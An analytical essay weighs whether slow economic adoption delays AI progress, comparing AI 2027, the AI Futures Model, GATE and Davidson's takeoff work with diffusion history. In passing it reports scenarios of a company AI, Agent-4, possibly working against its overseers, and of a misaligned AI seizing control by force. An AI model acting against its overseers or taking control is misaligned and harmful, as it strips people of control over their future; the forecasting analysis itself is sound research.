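These delays are short compared with those in the macroeconomic models, but AI improves a great deal during them. In June 2027 OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month, and by September it makes that much every week. A release delay of a few months therefore leaves the public with systems that lag OpenBrain's internal ones by what would ordinarily be years of research.

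By June, OpenBrain is running 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6 percent of its computing power and using another 25 percent for experiments. Removing its human researchers would slow the work by half. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing research, thinking at about 50 times human speed, and the company's staff can barely follow their work.

AI 2027 includes some slow adoption outside AI companies. In mid-2025, AI agents that can order food or fill in a spreadsheet struggle to find a wide audience, although many companies fit them into their work. In late 2026, the US Department of Defense starts buying more from OpenBrain, but its procurement process slows integration. Adoption speeds up in July 2027 with the cheaper version of Agent-3, which is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Companies almost stop hiring new programmers, and start-ups offer to replace nearly every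 kind of office work. These events come from the writers' judgement about how people would react, not from any of the supplements.

### From superintelligence to factories

AI 2027's story splits in October 2027, when a committee of OpenBrain leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, which may be working against them. In the "race" ending, they keep using it. Powerful officials get access to Agent-5 in December, and the public gets it in mid-2028. America and China then create special economic zones, where AI plans production and governments waive most regulations. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million new robots a month. This robot economy would double in about a year if it were cut off from the rest of the world, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster.

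In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and OpenBrain builds safer systems. AI 2027 calculates robot production more clearly in this ending. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain starts buying factories in February 2028, and output is on course to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

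Both production figures are judgements, as are the dates when OpenBrain releases its systems. Superintelligence arrives four months later in the slowdown ending than in the race ending, yet mass production of robots arrives about six months earlier. A model that linked factory output to AI's abilities would be unlikely to produce this combination, so the dates are best read as illustrations of how fast production might grow.

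AI 2027 describes its story up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because until then it could mostly extend existing trends. It states that AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times faster or slower. At the slow end, research that fills one year in the story would take five, which would change the timeline more than doubling every release delay would.

### The AI Futures Model

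In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its separate timelines and takeoff forecasts with a single model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model estimates how AI's ability to do software research on AI will grow, and how much this will speed up the research. It divides the process into three stages.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", which can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. To estimate when this will happen, the model extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete to a guessed length that would be enough. It also allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, AI's growing help with research, and a steepening of the trend as systems approach the point where no task is too long for them.

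In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary. How long the stage lasts depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the first automated coder's taste is, and how quickly taste improves. Faster coding helps less and less, because researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

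The third stage runs from the superhuman researcher to superintelligence. As researchers use up the easier ideas, each further improvement takes more effort, but researchers with better research taste get more from each experiment. If taste improves fast enough, then even with no more chips, every doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the last, and superintelligence can follow within months. Otherwise, progress slows until the company gets more computing power.

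None of these stages includes adoption by outside customers. Physical production affects the model's results only through the supply of computing power, which may grow more slowly if chip factories, energy or investment fall short. The model also omits AI's effects on hardware research, hardware production and the general economy.

Lifland corrects for these omissions by hand. With his inputs, the model gives a 43 percent chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within three years. He raises this to 60 percent, mainly because AI could help design and build chips and automate other work even if software research alone proved too slow. For superintelligence within one year, he raises the chance only from 26 to 30 percent, since factories have longer lead times than software. Deployment therefore makes a fast takeoff more likely in his forecast. If companies outside the AI industry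 took more than three years to put AI to work, much of the 17-point increase would be unjustified.

The new model puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 version did. AI Futures Project attributes the change mostly to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less to new evidence about AI's progress. Lifland's version gives a median of late 2030, which he moves to mid-2032 to allow for data shortages and mistakes in the model. Kokotajlo also moved his forecast later, although he still leaned intuitively towards expecting an automated coder within five years.

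By comparison, AI 2027's race ending has only 21 months between the superhuman coder and the production of a million robots a month. Revising one assumption about research therefore moved the forecast further than removing every later delay in the story would have.

The project's comparison with older models also shows how much capability dates depend on current data. Without any new assumption about adoption, Davidson's model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s when the user enters more recent growth in computing power and algorithms, and GATE's median settings give 2034.

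### Revenue as indirect evidence of adoption

The project's equations leave out customers, but it also estimates AI companies' revenue. In December 2025 it put the revenue of frontier AI companies at roughly $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of today's world economy, around the end of 2031.

This forecast depends heavily on growth continuing at the same pace. Revenue has to rise 5,000-fold, which takes six years if it grows 4.1-fold each year but more than 12 if it only doubles, moving the date to 2038. Slow adoption would delay the forecast in this way without changing the main model's date for an automated coder. The project gives the revenue trend some weight in its overall views but prefers to forecast capability, because revenue trends often change and nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate human-level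 AI.

An August 2026 revision uses company revenue as one of its anchors. It associates a roughly tenfold increase in revenue with a 15-point gain on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI. If that conversion rate is constant, a doubling of revenue corresponds to about 4.5 points and a 4.1-fold increase to about nine.

Revenue is useful here because companies rarely keep paying for a system that only does well on tests. But like output in the model of Korinek and colleagues, revenue reflects both capability and adoption. If hospitals and banks doubled their spending on an AI system that had not improved, the conversion would still show 4.5 points of progress. A company that kept its best system for research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, would earn no revenue from it, so its revenue would understate what its AI could do.

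In a note to its 2025 predictions, AI 2027 cites an Epoch estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about 50-fold a year. As prices fall, customers could use far more AI of the same quality without spending more.

AI 2027's near-term predictions about capability and revenue are easier to check than its predictions about adoption. It predicted that agents in mid-2025 would score 65 percent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. These targets are as precise as the $35 billion in revenue predicted for 2026, although OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The predictions about adoption in 2025 are much looser. "Many companies" fit agents into their work, but the scenario doesn't specify how many companies or how much of the work.

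Revenue and research automation have also moved in different directions relative to the scenario. If a leading company began 2026 with annualized revenue of $20 billion, and that rate grew by a factor of 4.1 during the year, it would earn about $44 billion in 2026, more than OpenBrain does in the scenario. Yet by then the AI 2027 team had moved its forecast for automated coding several years later. Strong sales are therefore weak evidence that the rest of the scenario is on schedule, because they can occur alongside slower progress towards automated research.

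### Why the authors treat wider adoption as secondary

Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software because software improvements feed back into research fastest, without the wait for factories that slows hardware in Davidson's model. They also expect companies to automate AI research before most other work, because the incentive is strong, the companies already hold much of the data, and the work is almost entirely cognitive. They point out that programming has been among the jobs most exposed to automation so far.

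The plot of AI 2027 also makes adoption lags matter less to a reader worried mainly about people losing control of their future. In the race ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept that control, and the public gets Agent-5 about six months later. Whether hospitals then take one year or ten to adopt it doesn't affect who is in control, so a model of hospital adoption would add little for this reader.

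Ege Erdil, who worked on GATE, and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's value will come from broad use across the economy rather than from research, because research and development explains only about 20 percent of labour productivity growth and most of the rest comes from giving workers more equipment. They also think AI research needs such a wide range of abilities that companies may automate it after ordinary work. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that most of AI's value may end up outside research, but that automated research could still produce huge advances quickly.

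The reply is valid within limits, because an activity can account for a small share of economic value and still determine when a technology arrives. But it assumes that research can keep accelerating without much help from the rest of the economy, which is a separate dispute. It also doesn't support the scenario's dates for robots, since factories have to buy and install equipment however good the software is.

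### How fast could factories switch to robots?

AI 2027 takes its main precedent from the Second World War, when car factories in the United States and elsewhere switched to making planes and tanks. Kokotajlo used the same comparison in a podcast interview. According to Rodriguez's summary, he expects superintelligent systems to put their resources into robotics once their lack of physical reach limits them, and to create a robot economy within months.

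In AI 2027, the conversion goes about five times faster than it did in the war. AI 2027 justifies this speed by the number and skill of the managers. Around a million superintelligent systems direct the work, telling each worker through a phone where to fit the next part and tracking every supplier's deliveries. AI 2027 also cites a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the normal time. It treats this claim with great caution, and would otherwise have assumed much faster growth.

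One fast project is weak evidence that a whole industry could build as quickly. A determined buyer can get a data centre built early by paying suppliers to put its order first, but suppliers cannot put every factory's order first. Better coordination would reduce wasted time and idle machines. It would help less where suppliers' equipment was already running all day, and adding more equipment would also take time.

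Wartime factories also made products that engineers largely understood, while a robot as dexterous as a person would be a new product. AI 2027 answers that several companies will have built large fleets of robots by 2027, which would provide data and some existing factories. It also predicts that AI will do much of the testing in simulation. This is a reasonable answer for the design work, but it makes the schedule depend on progress in robotics before superintelligence arrives.

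To estimate how fast a robot economy could grow, AI 2027 compares a factory's weight with the weight of its products. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 750,000 cars a year, which weigh about 1.5 million tons. The factory itself weighs about 600,000 tons, an estimate scaled by floor area from the weight of the Empire State Building, so it produces its own weight in cars in roughly five months. AI 2027 concludes that a robot economy run by superintelligence might reproduce itself in less than a year, and perhaps eventually in weeks, as some plants and insects do.

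The comparison leaves out most of the supply chain. Much of a car's weight reaches the factory as steel, batteries and finished parts, and a self-reproducing economy would also have to copy the mines, mills and power stations behind them. The authors reply that the robot economy would at first buy materials from human suppliers and later open new mines with better technology. That explains where the materials come from, but the robots still have to build the extra mines and mills before their economy has doubled.

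The story also seems to have too few robots for the social changes it describes. Starting from a million a month at the end of 2028, with output doubling every 7 to 12 months, factories would make about 20 million robots during 2029. If these ran day and night, they could cover the hours of roughly 80 million full-time workers. That might be enough for much of the physical work in the United States, but not for a world with more than three billion workers, and most of the zones' output goes into building more factories. Yet by late 2029 almost everyone in the race ending is idle or only pretending to work. For that to happen, production would have to double much faster than stated, or each robot would have to replace many people.

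In AI 2027, the speed of deployment depends as much on politics as on engineering. Governments waive regulations in special economic zones because America and China are in an arms race, and investors supply trillions of dollars. Ordinary delays remain outside the zones. The FDA reviews new medicines at record speed, but AI 2027 still describes the process as "excruciatingly slow". Without the arms race, factories might face similar delays.

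If the conversion went only as fast as it did in wartime, it would take about two years instead of the four to six months in the two endings. Factories would then reach a million robots a month in 2030 instead of 2028, but superintelligence would arrive on the same date.

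## Whether slow adoption delays the AI itself

In AI 2027, slow factories leave the date of superintelligence unchanged only if AI companies can keep improving their systems without much income from ordinary customers such as hospitals and banks. Forecasters disagree about whether they can. If sales pay for the chips that train the next system, a deployment lag delays new capabilities as well as their impact. If investors pay for the chips because of what they expect AI to do later, and the companies' own AI does much of the research, customers can take ten years to adopt AI without delaying its development.

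A rough calculation suggests that the delay from slow adoption depends heavily on how investors respond to lower sales. Suppose an AI company's budget triples every year, with a third of it coming from sales and the rest from investors. Slow adoption then sets sales back by a year, to a third of what they would have been. If investors still contribute the same amount, the budget falls by two-ninths, and the company reaches any given level of spending less than three months late. If investors cut their contributions in proportion to sales, it reaches that level a full year late.

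### Three channels from use back to development

Adoption can speed up AI development in three ways. First, when people use AI, they raise the revenue of AI companies and eventually the output of the whole economy, and part of both goes into chips and research. Second, AI developers and their suppliers can adopt AI themselves, for instance to write training code, run experiments or design chips. Third, use can produce new data. If radiologists correct an AI tool every day, its developer may get examples that no public website contains.

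Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combine the three channels in one condition. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stopped growing. In simplified form, the condition is

R + y × (T + D + X) > 1

R is the strength of the research loop after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. In this loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. The term y is the percentage rise in output when AI becomes 1 percent more capable. T and D are the percentage gains in capability from 1 percent more training compute and 1 percent more training data. X is the gain from using more computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers.

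Slow adoption lowers y, which weakens everything in the condition except R. But y can also stand for a single AI company's budget, which includes money from investors, so y may be high even while customers buy little.

None of the models described so far contains all of these channels, and the model of Korinek and colleagues contains none of them.

| Channel | Davidson | *GATE* | Korinek and colleagues | AI Futures Model |
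|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for chips | Yes, from world output, but not from AI companies' revenue | Yes, from the planner's investment | No | No, the supply of computing power is an input |
| AI used in AI research | Yes, in software and hardware | Only by raising the output that pays for research | No | Yes, in software |
| AI used in chip production | Yes, through general output | Yes, through general output | No | No, though Lifland adjusts for it by hand |
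| Data from use | No | No | No | No, though Lifland allows for data shortages by hand |

GATE depends on the money channel much more than Davidson's model does. Potlogea and Ho explain in a footnote that software in GATE can become hundreds of times more efficient within a year only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000 percent. GATE therefore rules out what happens in AI 2027, where OpenBrain advances rapidly through research while the rest of the economy barely changes.

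No model in the table represents data from use. Davidson thinks including data could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly developers can get more of it. He notes that the supply of high-quality data, unlike computing power, was not already doubling every one to three years.

### Davidson's case for short lags inside the industry

Davidson expects only small lags in AI research and chip production because these uses do not face customers. A company that runs a model on its own training code faces fewer regulations than a hospital, and it does not have to win over patients who distrust AI.

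In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, for much the same reasons as Kokotajlo and Lifland. They add that AI research often has clear measures of success. The 22 authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

AI companies' own figures support the claim that they adopt AI quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research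 computing power that runs coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, though that share may have started near zero.

The companies report all of these figures themselves, and each chooses what to measure. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates, from 0 to 5, how far current AI automates each one. These ratings are also judgements, but the people who make them do not work for the companies.

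Other businesses have seen much less change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which nine in ten of over 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. The survey is not directly comparable with most of the company figures, which measure use rather than effects. Still, the contrast is large enough to make Davidson's claim about research plausible.

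Widespread use of AI raises code output more than it speeds up research. Anthropic reports that the amount of code its engineers merge per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But its staff estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold, and technical workers surveyed by METR estimated theirs at 1.4 to 2 times.

Davidson's argument is weaker for chip production, which involves many companies besides the AI developers. He thinks deployment lags might be long enough for fully capable AI to arrive before earlier systems have had much effect on hardware. Public opposition can also stop projects that have little contact with consumers, such as data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

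### The case for broad automation

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argue that AI's value will come mainly from ordinary work. They cite research's small share of productivity growth, mentioned earlier, and point out that American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. AI that does ordinary work therefore has a far larger market than AI that does research.

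The larger market matters for AI progress because a richer economy can buy more chips. *Explosive growth from AI automation* describes a feedback loop in which people reinvest part of the economy's output in AI workers, which enlarges the effective workforce and raises output further.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that research inside AI companies can accelerate for long without this wider growth. Research requires experiments, which use computing power. Software efficiency and the computing power available for experiments have both been growing by a factor of three to four a year, which suggests that one may depend on the other. If AI supplied unlimited researchers but the number of chips stayed fixed, they would end up waiting for results.

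How soon that happens depends on how well additional thinking can replace additional experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 when a shortage of one input sharply limits what more of the other can achieve. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, but they cite an estimate of 0.7 for workers and equipment in American manufacturing. They calculate that at that value, a software-only acceleration would fade before efficiency improved tenfold.

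Companies could escape the limit by getting more chips. AI could speed up chip production, but Erdil and Barnett say it would first have to be widely deployed throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the industries that supply it. They disagree with Davidson about how much of the economy has to adopt AI before chip production speeds up. The lag could be short if only chip designers and factories have to adopt it, but if mines, power companies and equipment makers also have to, ordinary adoption lags would delay AI development too.

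They also argue that research requires too many different abilities for companies to automate it first. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, only one of which is among the five most important. But medical scientists handle toxic materials and tissue samples, while most AI researchers work at computers, so the example is good evidence against early automation of medical research but much weaker evidence about AI research. Research's share of productivity growth is also limited as evidence, because it measures how much research contributes to the whole economy, not what makes AI improve.

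The argument about experiments is harder to answer. Chan and colleagues, who take a software-driven explosion seriously, agree that it could not happen if experiments needed proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grew. They consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

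A newer economic model, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that accelerating AI progress might need only a little automation outside software research. The model includes feedback between different kinds of research and the extra research funding that comes from higher output. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, meaning growth that becomes infinite in finite time, within six years. If this is roughly right, most customers could adopt AI slowly without preventing the acceleration. But the result assumes full automation of software research, which Erdil and Barnett expect only after AI has automated much ordinary work.

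### How strong the research loop is now

If the research loop were strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, slow adoption could not stop it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength, R, as a product of three numbers. One is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is about 1 because they take both to triple every year. Another is how much capability rises when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, which they put at about 6.5 percent, using a measure derived from Epoch's Capabilities Index.

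The remaining number is how much more research a company gets done when its AI gains one point on the index. R exceeds 1 if a one-point gain increases the company's research by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from the beginning of that period did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. If the fourfold gain later reported by Anthropic's staff is correct, engineers gained about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required roughly a ninefold gain.

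The 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the self-reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and faster engineers do not increase total research effort by the same factor, because research also needs computing power. A twofold gain, at the top of the range in METR's survey, would give about 4 percent per point.

The 15 percent threshold could also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, but Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. At 1.9 the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, just below the 9 percent estimate. However, Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* warns that historical returns may be a poor guide if research is hard to do in parallel. The gain per point has probably also risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show.

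On the central estimate, AI progress in 2026 still depends on growing supplies of chips and staff. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies grows two- to threefold. Both cost money, so slow adoption could delay better AI if it reduces the funding available. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of this calculation, partly because they expect them to work more slowly.

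### What AI can learn without customers

Slow adoption, by limiting data, affects some abilities much more than others. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers can partly replace that text by letting a model attempt problems and learn from whether its answers work. This doesn't require customers, and neither does AI research, where an AI can change some code, run it and measure the result.

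In biology and other fields, feedback may have to come from slower and more expensive real-world work. If few hospitals use a diagnostic system, its developer may have little evidence about which diagnoses were right. Slow adoption could then delay medical AI without delaying AI that writes code. Companies can also buy training data from specialist firms, but Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of this spending.

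Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The research loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could become much better at optimising code while improving slowly at work that depends on data from customers. They consider an acceleration in narrow capabilities more likely in the near term, though a narrow system might discover methods that help it learn other kinds of work.

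Slow adoption may therefore delay the last tasks AI learns more than the first. An automated coder could arrive on schedule even if AI that can do all cognitive tasks, the milestone in Davidson's model, arrives late.

### Who pays for the computing power

Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, and faster at some, including Anthropic. But Cunningham and colleagues report that outside investors, who expect future income, still fund most of the companies' spending. Chan and colleagues write that the leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

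Development may still depend on adoption even when the money arrives before the customers do, because investors may be paying in advance for adoption they expect. The $500 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on its Stargate data centres over several years was about 25 times the AI Futures Project's estimate of frontier AI companies' yearly revenue at the end of 2025. That revenue would pass $500 billion a year in about three years if it tripled annually, and in four to five years if it only doubled. An investment that looks sensible to someone who expects revenue to triple each year can therefore look risky to someone who expects slower growth.

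Total investment therefore can't show which view is right, because both views are consistent with high spending and with spending far below GATE's optimum. Investors might spend less than the optimum because they expect slow adoption or because they doubt that AI will improve. Today's slow sales may have no effect on funding until investors lose patience and cut it sharply. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for computing power to depart from its current trend.

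A better test would track funding when sales and capability move in different directions. Suppose a company releases a much better model, but customers adopt it more slowly than investors expected. If funding depends on adoption, investors should demand a larger share of the company for the same money, lenders should charge more, and the company should order fewer chips. If funding depends on capability, it should be no harder to raise than before. Cunningham and colleagues ask for estimates of how AI companies' financing costs respond to changes in capability. The test would also require estimates of how those costs respond to disappointing sales when capability has not changed. It would need several such episodes, because financing costs also move with interest rates and the stock market.

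Even if funding fell, AI could keep improving at the same pace if automated research made up for having fewer chips. To test this, outsiders would have to check whether algorithmic efficiency improves faster as AI does more of the research, even when the supply of computing power grows more slowly. They would need to know how much computing power companies use to train each new model, and how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Companies publish little about what they spend on people and experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what they spend on running AI researchers.

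## Whether delays shrink as AI becomes more capable

Although slow adoption may hold back better AI, more capable systems may also be adopted faster. Most of the forecasts described so far leave out this second effect. A fixed shift applies the same lag to every system, and the macroeconomic curves use a pace that economists estimated largely from earlier technologies. If customers can deploy a stronger system with less delay, these methods date its effects too late and may get the order of events wrong.

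Arguments for long, stable delays are based mostly on history, while those against them point to how a very capable AI would differ from earlier technologies such as the electric motor or the personal computer.

### Forty years from power station to productivity

The best-known example of a long delay is the electrification of American factories. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990) used it to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Edison's companies opened the first central power stations in New York and London in the early 1880s. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, by the turn of the century only 3 percent of homes used electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. David finds no marked effect on manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, when motors supplied slightly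 more than half of factories' mechanical power.

Existing buildings and machines caused much of the delay in electrifying factories. A steam engine drove a whole factory through overhead shafts and belts, and many owners at first used electric motors to turn the same shafts. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor, because they could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But an owner whose steam-powered plant still ran well had little reason to scrap it.

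David's forty-year figure measures the time from the first commercial supply of power to a visible change in output, so it includes both the adoption lag and the delay between use and output. It also covers only one technology in one country, so it can't show whether lags have shortened over time.

### Lags across countries and technologies

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, adds newer digital and energy technologies and estimates an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries. Both studies find that lags have shortened.

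These averages measure how long a technology takes to reach a country, and they mix rich countries with poor ones. They are weak evidence of how long a hospital in Boston takes to adopt a tool that a company in California already sells.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) separates when a technology arrives in a country from how much people then use it. A later version, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), explains the method and applies it to 25 technologies in 139 countries. Plotted over time, the use of a technology follows a curve of roughly the same shape in every country, but the curves are shifted horizontally and vertically. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and the size of this shift is the adoption lag, much like L in the fixed-shift equation. A lower curve means the country uses the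 technology less intensively, even long after it arrived.

Over two centuries, poor countries came closer to rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. Developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization's paper. A technology can therefore arrive quickly and still be used little, so a rapid increase in first-time AI users may not mean rapid economic change.

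Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrink by about 4 percent a year. At that pace, a gap takes 17 years to halve. The gaps have closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. They also found that diffusion does not follow a logistic curve once the data include intensity of use. The S-curves in the macroeconomic forecasts may therefore describe the share of firms that use AI better than they describe the share of work AI does.

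This evidence supports the claim that delays are long much better than the claim that they are stable. In Comin and Mestieri's data, the average lag falls from more than a century for steamships to less than ten years for the internet, which is good evidence that lags can shrink. It is weak evidence that greater capability shrinks them, because newer technologies may have spread faster for reasons unrelated to what they could do. The internet, for instance, could use existing telephone lines.

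### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the spread of those products. Methods may improve quickly, but people and organisations change their habits, contracts and laws at their own pace. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because hospitals need evidence that each new use is safe.

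Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is really spreading faster than personal computers did, and they put much weight on how intensively people use it. They cite a survey which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, about two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent three years after their first mass-market product. But AI assisted with just 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, and a chatbot costs far less to try than a computer did in the 1980s.

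Slow deployment could also slow the technology itself in fields where developers can't build the next generation until the current one is in use. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, gives the example of self-driving cars, which have taken so long partly because developers need field trials to collect data for the next version of the software.

The argument that delays will persist as AI becomes more capable is most convincing for delays that come from law, liability and trust. A regulator that wants two years of patient outcomes before approving a diagnostic tool has to wait two years, however good the tool is. The argument is less convincing for engineering delays, such as the time needed to connect a tool to a hospital's records, because a more capable AI might do that work itself.

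### An AI that works like a remote employee

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for shrinking delays in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI companies to build a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a company as a new remote employee would. It would use the same software and messaging tools as its colleagues and work on a project for weeks.

If a hospital's billing department adopts an AI tool that can only read invoices, engineers have to connect it to the records system, and managers have to redesign the job so that people handle everything else. An AI that could do the whole job would let the hospital reuse its existing process for taking on a remote billing clerk, who needs an account, a manual and someone to answer questions.

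Aschenbrenner concludes that companies may still be integrating weaker systems when the remote worker arrives. Much of those systems' value would never appear, and AI's economic effect would then rise suddenly. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* mentions a similar idea, which it calls the "sonic boom" argument. If AI goes from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it within a few years, most firms won't have time to redesign jobs for the systems in between.

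A strong AI could also do the integration by writing the software that connects it to the records system, correcting badly entered data, testing itself on last year's invoices and preparing the documents an auditor wants. The cost of fitting a general model to one firm's task, which kept most computer-vision work from being worth automating, would then fall with the price of AI.

In Davidson's terms, both changes would reduce the necessary lag, which is the time organisations would need if they made adoption a priority. Davidson adds that better AI may bring the actual lag closer to the necessary one. A hospital can put off for years a project that would save 2 percent of its billing costs, but it has a strong reason to begin one that would save 80 percent.

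David's history suggests one weakness in the argument. Electric motors that turned the old shafts were also drop-in replacements, and they brought modest gains until owners rebuilt their factories. A hospital that gave a clerk's job to an AI would likewise keep the forms, approvals and handovers it designed for people. The comparison isn't exact, since an AI clerk might cost a small fraction of a salary, while the early motors saved much less. Drop-in AI would probably bring one gain quickly and a further, perhaps larger one only after slow reorganisation.

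An employee also has things that software lacks, such as a professional licence and personal liability for fraud. Hospitals, insurers and courts would have to agree on who is responsible when an AI clerk submits false claims. More capable AI would make fewer errors, but that would not settle who is responsible for them. The argument also covers only work that people can do remotely, so it gives no reason to expect short lags for nursing or robot production.

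### When strong AI overtakes weak AI

Suppose a weak AI arrives in year 0, and hospitals need eight years to put it to use because they have to rebuild their billing systems around it. A strong AI arrives in year 3, and hospitals need only two years to adopt it. They are using the strong AI by year 5, three years before they would have been using the weak one. Most of them would presumably abandon their work on adopting the weak AI.

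More generally, let L(t) be the lag for a system that arrives in year t. People start using that system in year

U(t) = t + L(t)

and U changes with the arrival date at the rate

U′(t) = 1 + L′(t)

If the lag between a system's arrival and its use is constant, systems come into use as far apart as they arrived. If the lag falls by less than one year per year, they come into use closer together. If it falls by more than one year per year, later systems come into use before earlier ones. This happens in the example, where the lag falls from eight years to two over three years, or by two years per year.

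The next table keeps the weak system's eight-year lag and varies the strong system's.

| Strong system's lag | Year it comes into use | Compared with the weak system in year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 | 3 years earlier |
| 4 years | 7 | 1 year earlier |
| 6 years | 9 | 1 year later |
| 8 years | 11 | 3 years later |
| 10 years | 13 | 5 years later |

Suppose one AI system takes eight years to come into use, and a more capable system arrives three years after it. The later system comes into use first only if its lag is less than five years. But impact can grow faster than capability even if the order doesn't change. With a six-year lag, the later system comes into use only one year after the earlier one.

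Davidson raises this possibility, but his own central estimate belongs nearer the bottom of the table. He roughly estimates that capability will take three years to rise and actual use will take ten, which implies that the lag between them grows by about seven years. One reason is that he expects people to resist letting AI do work such as running a government. The lag then depends on the task as well as the system, and the tasks people are most reluctant to hand over may be the last ones AI takes on.

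Davidson still thinks most of AI's impact might come quite suddenly after AI surpasses people. Companies that had kept their best systems for research would have a strong incentive to sell them once further improvement became difficult, and could start deploying superhuman AI all at once. Such a system might also use honest arguments and good evidence to persuade regulators to allow wider use so that it could cure diseases.

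In the most extreme case in the *Takeoff speeds report*, regulation keeps AI from having almost any economic effect until a system that does not share human goals takes control by force. Davidson thinks lags could make the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI being able to kill everyone many years shorter than his model predicts. AI could even become able to kill everyone before it adds that much to output.

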